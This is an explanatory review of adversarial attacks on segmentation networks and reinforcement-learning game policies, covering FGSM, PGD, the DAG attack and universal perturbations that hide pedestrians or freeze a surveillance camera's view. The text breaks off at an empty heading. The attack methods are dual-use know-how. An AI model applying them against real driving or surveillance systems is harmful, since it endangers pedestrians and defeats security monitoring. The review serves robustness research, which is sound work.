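# Adversarial Perturbations Against Image Segmentation and Reinforcement-Learning Policies at Test Time

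## Background: segmentation networks, control policies and bounded input changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a trained machine-learning model, computed to make the model give a wrong output. The best-known targets are image classifiers, neural networks that give one label to a whole image. An attacker can change the label by shifting the brightness of the pixels by amounts that a person would not notice. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with an effective way of finding such perturbations for neural networks. From 2017, researchers applied the same methods to networks that label every pixel of an image, and to networks that control an agent, such as a robot or a video-game player, one action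 at a time.

### Measuring a small change

A digital image is a list x of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and an attacker adds a perturbation η to it. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes the attacker's task as finding the smallest η that makes the model label x + η differently from x. Experimenters often instead fix the largest permitted change, the budget ε, and search within it for the perturbation that does the most harm.

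The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images (the square root of the summed squared changes), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses game screens of 84 × 84 pixels, four frames at a time, which makes 28,224 values between 0 and 1. If every value moves by 0.01, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, an ℓ2 size of 1.68 and an ℓ1 size of about 282. An attacker limited to an ℓ1 size of 282 could instead turn 282 values from full black to full white and leave the other 27,942 alone, which a viewer would notice immediately even though only one value in a hundred changed.

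A common ℓ∞ budget for small photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a robustness-testing framework that still uses this budget by default.

The attacker finds the harmful direction by computing a gradient, as in training. A network learns by reducing a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output for input x departs from the correct answer y. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ shows how to adjust them. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

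### From a linear model to the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. A perturbation changes the score by w·η, the sum of wᵢηᵢ over all n values. Under an ℓ∞ budget each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. Since no term in the sum affects another, the attacker can maximise them separately, taking +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

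η = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight.

That product can be large even when each change is small, because n is large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute size, moving one value by a single brightness step, 1/255, shifts the score by about 0.00004. Moving every value by one step, each in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by 5.9. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, that is enough to raise the probability of a class from 5% to 95%. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because the individual shifts mostly cancel. If the weights are roughly equal in size, the typical total shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

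A deep network is not linear, but near any given image one can approximate its loss by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Putting the gradient in the place of w gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, altering each pixel by no more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger change per pixel (ε = 0.25), which still leaves the digits readable to people. One of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

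They concluded that networks fail because they are too linear. That explanation has held up less well than FGSM itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a line through the input space. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same linear piece. They did not, and the output bent more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM therefore works as an approximation, and its single straight step can miss more damaging inputs nearby.

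### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π clips the result back into the budget. If ε = 8 and α = 2, measured in brightness levels, a pixel that starts at 100 can move by 2 at each step but always stays between 92 and 108. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the budget.

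Mądry and colleagues tested how much the repeated steps strengthen the attack. They trained a model on PGD-altered images so that it would learn to resist them, a defence known as adversarial training, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The model labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks with the same budget, its accuracy fell to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on a model's real robustness, because a better attack may always lower it. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, since the final losses clustered tightly when they restarted it 100,000 times around a single image. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. NIST describes a history of defences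 that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

Classifiers have since become more robust, but with some loss of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models, published up to 2024, that were trained to resist attacks. The most robust model labelled 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks at 8/255, so the attacks still succeed on about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of clean images correctly.

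### A label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class, such as road, person or sky. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) showed how to turn an ordinary image classifier into a segmentation network. They replaced the classifier's last layers with filters that slide across the image, producing a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single list, and then enlarged the grid to the size of the image. On PASCAL, a standard test set of photographs, the network computes 21 scores for each pixel and labels it with the highest-scoring class, so a 500 × 500 image gets 250,000 labels.

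An attacker can apply FGSM and PGD to this design without modification, because the training loss sums the losses at all the pixels into a single number. Changing one pixel can also affect labels far away from it, because each point on the coarse grid depends on a wide window of the input, 404 pixels across in the main network.

The experiments repeatedly use two scores, pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU). Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. The intersection over union (IoU) of a class is the number of pixels correctly given that class divided by the number that belong to it in the ground truth, the prediction, or both. If nᵢⱼ is the number of pixels of class i that the network labels j, and tᵢ is the number of pixels of class i, then the IoU of class i is nᵢᵢ / (tᵢ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ). The mIoU is the average IoU over the classes.

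Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of a pedestrian, and the network mislabels one pixel of each class. An attacker then makes the network label every pixel as road.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Road pixels labelled correctly | 89 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Pedestrian pixels labelled correctly | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pixel accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| IoU, road | 89/91 = 97.8% | 90/100 = 90% |
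| IoU, pedestrian | 9/11 = 81.8% | 0/10 = 0% |
| mIoU | 89.8% | 45% |

Pixel accuracy falls by eight points, while mIoU halves. Real data are similarly imbalanced. About three quarters of the PASCAL pixels are background, so a network that labels everything as background would score about 75% on pixel accuracy and less than 4% on mIoU. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) notes that IoU also penalises pixels wrongly added to a class. Even so, a network can fail on an entire class with little effect on mIoU, because with 21 classes, one class's IoU falling to zero lowers the mean by at most 1/21.

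### Policies, returns and value functions

A controller makes its decisions in sequence. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out as a loop. At each step t the agent observes a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. The environment answers with a reward rₜ and a next state sₜ₊₁, drawn from probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, π. It may name one action or give a probability to each. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the return, the total reward over an episode:

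G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the discounted sum. Many experiments report the undiscounted sum.

The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Both obey a recursion, which for V is V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true state of the environment from the observation that reaches the agent, which may be partial. Attackers exploit this difference when they falsify a camera image without moving anything in front of the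 camera.

Most of the attacked policies are trained with one of three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) uses parallel updates to train an "actor", which gives the probabilities of the actions, and a "critic", which estimates V. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also trains a policy directly, but it removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, which guards against destructively large steps. In practice PPO also learns a value function, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

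### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, or query the victim repeatedly and work from its outputs. Mądry and colleagues tested transfer on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step PGD with its own gradients, 64.2% with gradients from a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean score, with gradients from a copy with ordinary training. NIST reports that recent query-based methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

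FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is computed once and added to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single pattern for each of six classifiers that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of photographs it had not been fitted to. No value in these patterns exceeded 10 on the 255-step scale. An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for every incoming frame can still use such a pattern.

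An adversarial patch occupies one region of the image and can look like anything, because it isn't meant to be inconspicuous. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's output changed from banana with 97% confidence to toaster with 99% confidence. The attack was targeted, meaning that it was designed to produce one chosen wrong answer, whereas any wrong answer counts as success in an untargeted attack. Brown and colleagues expected a segmentation network to label such a patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene. There is some reason to doubt this, because these networks use a wide window of the input to label each pixel, so a patch could also affect labels outside its own region.

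All of these attacks change only the inputs to the trained model. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model's parameters during training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response to a pattern during training and later shows that pattern to the trained model. Test-time attacks require less of the attacker, though those seen outside laboratories are often cruder than the mathematical versions. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

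### Many labels from one change, and actions that return as inputs

An attacker only has to change one label to fool a classifier, but ruining the segmentation of a 500 × 500 photograph means changing most of its 250,000 labels with a single perturbation of limited size. The attacker's gradient sums the loss gradients from all those pixels, which may favor moving the same input value in opposite directions. Researchers first built universal perturbations for segmentation in 2017. Such a perturbation has to change most of the labels even in scenes the attacker has never seen.

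A policy often has only a handful of actions to choose from, but the effect of a wrong action is hard to judge because each action changes the state, which determines the next observation. A wrong turn of the wheel on an empty road may do no harm, because the policy can correct it at the next camera frame, while the same turn beside a wall ends the episode. A myopic attack picks each perturbation for its immediate effect and ignores where the agent will be ten steps later. The agent's own Q function is not a reliable measure of the damage either, because Q(s, a) assumes that the agent will follow its policy undisturbed from the next step on. If an attacker falsifies every observation, that assumption fails and the true loss can be far larger. Later work formalised this problem as the state-adversarial MDP.

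## 2017: the first attacks on image segmentation

Two research groups published the first attacks on segmentation networks in March and April 2017, one at Johns Hopkins University and Baidu, the other at Bosch and the University of Freiburg. It was not obvious beforehand that such attacks would work, because changing a pixel to spoil one label also affects many others. In the main network of Shelhamer and colleagues, the input windows of neighbouring points on the coarse output grid overlap in 372 of their 404 columns, and each input pixel falls inside the windows of about 160 grid points.

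The labels still conflict when the attacker follows the summed gradient. Suppose brightening a pixel would help to change 60 labels, while darkening it would help just as much with each of 100 others. The attacker darkens the pixel, and the 60 labels become harder to change. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) reasoned that, because of such conflicts, fewer perturbations should succeed against segmentation than against classification. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) later counted more than two million conditions, one for each pixel, that an attack must satisfy on a full-size image from Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes.

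The overlap can also help the attacker. The predictions for two adjacent pixels of the same wall depend on nearly the same input and are usually the same label, so a perturbation that changes one will often change the other. The conflict is likely to be worst where the attacker wants to affect nearby predictions differently, for instance when erasing a pedestrian but keeping the pavement behind.

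### Erasing people from a single image

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Fischer, Kumar and colleagues at Bosch and Freiburg tried to make a fully convolutional network miss the people in Cityscapes images. To create the target labelling for each image, they took the network's own labelling and gave every "person" pixel the class of the nearest pixel that was not a person. The result was a plausible street without people. The attack was close to PGD and changed the image in steps of one brightness level to lower the loss for the false labelling.

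They changed the labels of over 85% of the person pixels and left over 97% of the other pixels' labels unchanged, using roughly a dozen steps and an ε of about 10 of the 255 levels. They also tried perturbing only the pixels that show people. In their example, this still hid most of the person pixels, which suggests that the changes to those pixels cause most of the effect, even though the network also uses the surroundings.

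### The dense attack, step by step

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, wanted to make as many labels as possible wrong and designed a new attack for the purpose, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It works as follows:

1. For each image, shuffle the list of classes at random so that no class keeps its place. The shuffle gives every pixel a wrong label to aim for: all the dog pixels might become "train", and all the person pixels "sofa".
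2. Run the network and find the active pixels, meaning those that it still labels correctly.
3. For each active pixel n, take the gradient of the score for the wrong label l′ₙ minus the gradient of the score for the correct label lₙ, and add these up over the active pixels.
4. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is half a brightness level, and add it to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no active pixels remain or after 200 rounds.

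In symbols, with fₗ(X, n) for the score of class l at pixel n and Tₘ for the set of active pixels in round m, the change to the image X is

rₘ = Σₙ∈Tₘ [∇f_l′ₙ(X, n) − ∇f_lₙ(X, n)], scaled to 0.5 · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞

Step 2 drops a pixel's gradient from the sum once the pixel has any wrong label, even one other than its assigned label, so the gradient can no longer interfere with changing the remaining pixels. If the pixel reverts to the correct label, its gradient returns to the sum. The shuffle in step 1 probably also reduces interference, since it assigns the same wrong class to all the pixels of an object.

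Xie and colleagues tested DAG on 736 PASCAL images. The attack cut the mIoU of a fully convolutional network built on VGG-16, a standard 16-layer classifier, from 65.49% to 4.09%. It cut the mIoU of a version built on the older AlexNet from 48.04% to 3.98%. The attack took an average of 54 rounds on the VGG network and 32 on the AlexNet one, and fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels at the end.

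For simplicity, Xie and colleagues did not try to change the labels of background pixels. The background class alone could account for nearly all of the remaining 4.09%, since a mean of 4.09% over 21 classes corresponds to a total of 86%. The attack therefore reduced the scores of the twenty object classes nearly to zero, but it had to change only the minority of pixels that show objects.

The perturbations were faint, with a root-mean-square size on the VGG network of 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three quarters of a brightness level per pixel. To check that the pattern mattered and not just its strength, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each perturbation and added the result to the image. The mIoU was then 65.47%, almost the same as on clean images.

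They also added the perturbations computed on the VGG-based network to images for other networks:

| Network under attack | mIoU, clean images | mIoU, perturbations from the VGG-based network |
|---|---|---|
| The same network | 65.49% | 4.09% |
| Same design, larger training set | 67.09% | 16.36% |
| DeepLab, another segmentation design, also built on VGG-16 | 70.72% | 45.16% |
| Fully convolutional network built on AlexNet | 48.04% | 46.21% |
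| DeepLab built on the 101-layer ResNet | 76.11% | 73.98% |

The damage depended mostly on whether the two networks shared an underlying classifier, and less on whether they shared a task. Perturbations computed on a VGG-based object detector, which draws boxes around objects, lowered the VGG-based segmentation network's mIoU from 54.87% to 43.06% on a slightly smaller set of images. This drop was larger than those that segmentation perturbations caused in segmentation networks built on a different classifier. An attacker can target several known networks at once by adding their perturbations together. The sum of the AlexNet and VGG perturbations lowered both networks' mIoU below 5%, but lowered the ResNet-based DeepLab's only to 73.26%.

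DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of its perturbation. Each round can change a pixel value by up to half a level, so an average run of 54 rounds could in principle change one by 27 levels. Rony and colleagues describe DAG as a greedy algorithm that accumulates gradients until enough pixels are mislabeled, without trying to keep the perturbation small. On one Cityscapes network, DAG needed a median ℓ∞ size of about 6/255 to mislabel 99% of the pixels, whereas their own attack needed 0.24/255. The 2017 results therefore understate how fragile the networks were.

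### Attacking the score itself

Another attack that year questioned the choice of loss. DAG works on class scores and Fischer and colleagues used the training loss, but the usual measure of a segmentation is mIoU. Because mIoU counts labels, it stays constant under tiny changes to the image and then jumps when a label flips, so it has no useful gradient. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute that does have one:

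loss = P(γ > g(y) − g(ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here g(y) is the network's score for the correct labelling, g(ŷ) is its score for the labelling it predicts, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The term ℓ is the real measure of error, such as one based on IoU. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, which gives the attacker a gradient, and ℓ makes the size of that gradient depend on this error.

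On Cityscapes images, halving the mIoU this way took a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 0.0026, compared with 0.0037 using the ordinary training loss. In targeted attacks that ran to the end, the sizes were nearly equal, at 0.0392 and 0.0389, so attackers did not need the better loss to control the output. Cisse and colleagues could also make the network output the labelling of a different street or the outline of a cartoon character.

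### Two kinds of false scene

All these attacks need a new perturbation for each image. Metzen and colleagues instead computed a universal perturbation, designed to work across many images. Unlike Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in their work on classifiers, they aimed for a chosen output, a segmentation showing a false scene. They defined two types of target.

With a static target, the attacker wants the network to output the same labelling for every image. This suits attacks on a fixed surveillance camera. The attacker records how the network labels the empty scene, then uses the perturbation to make it output that labelling whatever happens in front of the camera. Metzen and colleagues give the example of burglars robbing a jewellery shop.

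A frozen scene would soon look wrong if the camera were moving, so a dynamic target changes with the image. It keeps the network's predicted labels except for one class, such as pedestrians. As in Fischer and colleagues' work, each pixel in that class takes the label of the nearest pixel from any other class, including car and road. The attacker builds these targets from the network's predictions, so they can compute the perturbation from any unlabelled street photographs.

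The dynamic target is an odd goal for a universal perturbation, because the same pattern has to remove pedestrians from the segmentations of images the attacker has never seen, without any information about where the pedestrians are.

### Weighing pixels against each other

For a static target, Metzen and colleagues minimised the ordinary segmentation loss, with the false labels in place of the true ones:

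J = (1/|I|) Σ J_cls(f(x)ᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all pixel positions (i, j) in the image I. J_cls is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the network's probability for the target label y at that pixel.

This loss fails for dynamic targets because pedestrians occupy so little of most images. If they cover 1% of the pixels, an attacker who does nothing already matches 99% of the target. Metzen and colleagues therefore introduced a weight ω between 0 and 1:

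J^ω = (1/|I|) [ω · Σ J_cls over pedestrian pixels + (1 − ω) · Σ J_cls over background pixels]

The weight ω ranges from 0, where only preserving the background counts, to 1, where only erasing pedestrians counts. They chose ω = 0.9999, which gives one pedestrian pixel as much weight as 9,999 background pixels.

They also noticed that pixels that already have the target label can hinder the attack on the rest. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as confidence in those labels rises, and the input changes that raise this confidence may undo progress on other pixels. The gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to the target class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Ten pixels that already have the target label with 80% probability therefore contribute 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, while two pixels still at 10% contribute 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the two groups need opposite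 changes to the input, the ten pixels that already have the target label can outweigh the other two.

Their remedy was to set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives it the target label with a confidence above τ = 0.75. DAG drops pixels for much the same reason, but does so as soon as they are misclassified, without requiring a particular label or a margin of confidence. The margin probably matters more for a universal perturbation, which also has to work on new images. Neither rule solved the problem, and researchers kept proposing better losses for years.

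### From one image to all of them

To make the perturbation universal, Metzen and colleagues averaged the gradient over m training images before each step. If Ξ is the perturbation, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th image and y⁽ᵏ⁾ its target, the update is

Ξ ← Clip_ε { Ξ − α · sign( (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓJ^ω(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + Ξ), y⁽ᵏ⁾) ) }

with a step α of one brightness level and 60 steps in all. Averaging adds competition between images to the competition between pixels. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, describe the images as pulling a shared perturbation in different directions.

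The perturbation may also overfit, relying on details of the particular streets in the training images. Metzen and colleagues used colour images of 1024 × 512 pixels, which give the attacker about 1.6 million values to choose, with only a few hundred or thousand training images. To limit overfitting, they computed a smaller tile and repeated it across the image, averaging the gradient over the copies as well as over the images. A tile of 512 × 512 pixels halves the number of free values.

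With dynamic targets, the attack hid almost all the pedestrian pixels in the training images, regardless of tile size or the number of training images. On new images, smaller tiles and more training images each hid more pedestrian pixels, but smaller tiles also damaged more of the background. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a later method by Mopuri and colleagues that needs no training images and is also effective against segmentation.

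### Results on Cityscapes

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a version of the fully convolutional network with finer output, which reached a mean IoU of 64.8% on clean validation images. For the static target, they chose the labelling of one Cityscapes street and used all 2,975 training images, without tiling. For the dynamic target, they used a 512 × 512 tile and the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. The table gives the results on validation images, which they did not use to compute the perturbations.

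| Budget ε (of 255) | Static: pixels matching the false scene | Dynamic: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic: background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 10, a level that people notice only on closer inspection, the network output nearly the same false street for every image. The static perturbation hardly overfitted, since the match with the false street was 92.7% on the training images and 91.0% on new ones. Part of the match would exist without any attack, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Metzen and colleagues give no figure for unaltered images, so the 60.9% match at ε = 2 is hard to judge. The rise to 91.0% at ε = 10 is stronger evidence that the attack worked.

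Erasing pedestrians worked less cleanly. At ε = 10, the attack hid every pedestrian pixel in the training images but only 92% in the validation images. Overfitting explains that gap but not the damage to the background, because the attack preserved only 87% of the background even in training. Losing 14% of the background in an image of this size means roughly 70,000 wrong labels. Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy result would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection. When they computed a separate perturbation for each image, they hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly, so the problems come from using one perturbation for every image.

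Raising the weight ω hides more of the pedestrian pixels but preserves less of the background. Without the weight, the attack hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. These figures were 70% and 94% at ω = 0.9, 83% and 91% at 0.99, and 92% and 86% at 0.9999.

These percentages do not show whether a car would fail to brake. A pedestrian pixel counts as hidden if it gets any other label, and an average of 92% could mean that a few pixels of each person are still labeled as pedestrian or that an occasional person is not hidden at all. Metzen and colleagues did not connect the network to a braking system.

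### Why the perturbation looks like the false scene

Metzen and colleagues could easily recognise the target street scene in the static perturbation, which has horizontal and vertical edges where that scene has buildings and fences. When they gave the network the perturbation without a photograph, its output strongly resembled the target.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network to produce a universal perturbation for the same target and the same type of victim. Their pattern also resembled the target, so the resemblance does not depend on the method of optimisation. Its success rate was almost identical, at 92.1% for ε = 10. When they let the generator adapt the perturbation to each image, the rate rose to 96.3%, so for a static target, using one perturbation for all images lowers the success rate by only about four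 points.

Mummadi and colleagues offer an explanation. An attacker who knows the image can both add features of the false scene and weaken the features that are really there. They show an image-specific perturbation that blurs the edges of actual windowsills while adding traces of vegetation from the target. A universal perturbation cannot blur the windowsills because the attacker doesn't know where they will be. It can only add features of the false scene, so it has to make them stronger.

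Metzen and colleagues suggest that such a faint drawing overrides a clear photograph because the attack exploits the networks' useful tolerance of changes in contrast. A network that recognises a fence in fog as well as in sunlight must respond to weak edges, and the perturbation supplies weak edges in the right arrangement. The researchers did not test this idea separately.

Later evidence from classifiers supports this. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, ran an image, a perturbation and their sum through a classifier and compared the three lists of class scores. With a targeted universal perturbation, the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation and barely correlated with those for the image. With a perturbation fitted to the one image, the scores for the sum stayed closer to the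 image's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the image acts as noise on top of them.

Mummadi and colleagues found further support when they trained a segmentation network on perturbations shared between several images, which made it more robust. The smallest universal perturbation they could find that made 95% of the network's pixel labels match the same false street grew from about 20 brightness levels to about 112. At that strength, the pattern of the target scene visibly dominates the original photograph.

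### Damage that transfers and control that does not

Metzen and colleagues also tested their perturbations in two settings they had not computed them for. The first used the same network on photographs from CamVid, another set of road scenes. With the static perturbation, the network still gave 78% of the pixels their target labels. The dynamic perturbation hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved the labels of 79.6% of the background pixels. An attacker therefore does not need photographs from the place where the attacked network will be used.

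They then kept the Cityscapes images but switched the network to PSPNet, which is more accurate. Adding the static perturbation lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, making its output almost useless. But the IoU between that output and the intended false street was only 9.5%, so the attacker had lost control over what the network would show instead.

If the perturbation were only a faint drawing of the target, a second network trained to recognise streets should have recognised the same street in it. The pattern must therefore depend partly on how FCN-8s in particular responds to edges and textures, even where a person can see the target in it.

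PSPNet's collapse looks inconsistent with the results of Xie and colleagues, whose perturbations barely affected a network built on a different classifier. Much of the difference is probably due to the strength of the perturbations. Xie and colleagues' attack, DAG, stops as soon as the attacked network's labels are wrong, and its perturbations averaged less than one brightness level, whereas Metzen and colleagues allowed changes of up to ten levels. A pattern that has to work on thousands of images may also depend less on the quirks of any one image, but neither group ran a comparison to separate the two causes.

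Metzen and colleagues state that their attack requires precise control of the digital image, which in practice means access somewhere between the camera's sensor and the network. A universal perturbation removes one obstacle to a physical attack, because the attacker does not need to know the camera's next image in advance. They left the other obstacles to future work and noted that no one had yet shown a practical attack on a driving or surveillance system. Some later researchers turned to visible patches for physical attacks, as in *OmniPatch* (2026), while others kept using digital perturbations and extended them to video, as in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026).

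## 2017: the first attacks on reinforcement-learning policies, and the choice of when to strike

Huang and colleagues published the first test-time attack on reinforcement-learning policies in February 2017, a few weeks before the first attacks on segmentation networks. They attacked agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Nobody could be sure beforehand that attacks on classifiers would also work on policies. A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy's own actions during training determine which states it learns from, so two policies for the same game can end up very different even if only their random starting weights differed. Some training algorithms might have produced policies that resist attack, and perturbations computed on one policy might not have worked on another.

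Unlike an attack on a classifier, an attack on a policy also involves choosing when to strike. An episode of a game contains hundreds or thousands of observations, and the attacker can alter all of them or only a few. Within months, two more groups studied this question of timing.

### From labels to actions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises a loss, and a loss needs a correct answer to compare the output with. A photograph of a dog has a correct label, but nobody records the correct action for every frame of a video game. Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action instead, on the assumption that a well-trained policy usually chooses well. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and a* is the action with the highest probability, the loss is

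J = −log π(a* | s)

Raising J makes the policy less likely to choose a*. The attack is untargeted, so it doesn't control which action the policy takes instead.

This works directly for policies that output probabilities. A DQN instead picks the action with the highest Q-value. Like mIoU, that choice stays constant under tiny changes to the image and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities:

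p(a) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / T)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and the temperature T, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. For example, Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 become probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. The probabilities change smoothly with the image. Only the attacker uses them, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

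Huang and colleagues compared perturbations under three norms, scaling each budget to match an ℓ∞ perturbation of strength ε. The ℓ∞ version is ordinary FGSM. Under the ℓ2 norm, each value changes in proportion to its gradient, so the most influential pixels change most. Under the ℓ1 norm, the attacker uses the whole budget on the few values with the largest gradients and changes each as much as possible. With ε = 0.001, the budget allows about 28 changes from full black to full white.

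### Results in four Atari games

Huang and colleagues trained policies to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can shift the policy. They trained five policies for every combination of game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes. The attack altered every observation.

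In many of these combinations, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, cut the score by half or more. If someone saved the altered screen as an ordinary 8-bit image, rounding would erase the perturbation. The result shows how fragile the policies were, but this version of the attack requires the attacker to change the numbers after the software has scaled the image and before the network receives them. Tampering with the screen or a camera feed would not be precise enough.

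All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies. Those trained with DQN were the most fragile, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For a given ε, ℓ1 perturbations did the most damage. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation against a DQN policy added a fake ball below the real one. The policy had chosen a good action for the original screen, but on the altered screen it missed the real ball and lost the point. A person can understand this mistake because the altered pixels look like the ball the policy has learned to follow. The ℓ∞ perturbation caused the same miss without adding anything a person could see.

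Huang and colleagues then computed the perturbations on a different policy from the one under attack, which the attacker could train in the same game. In the easier case, the attacker knew the victim's training algorithm and network design but not its weights. In the harder case, the attacker used a policy trained with another algorithm. The perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less, but for most games they still lowered the score considerably across algorithms, particularly at larger ε. The ℓ1 perturbations weakened the least, and for most games and algorithms they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. A likely reason is that any competent Pong policy has to follow the ball, so a fake ball misleads all of them, while the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on one network's weights.

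These results probably understate the problem, since FGSM takes a single step and Huang and colleagues chose it because it needs little computation. Some of its perturbations are also wasted, because changing a policy's action does harm only if the new action is worse, and for much of a game of Pong the paddle's position makes no difference.

### Noise, gradients and the value function

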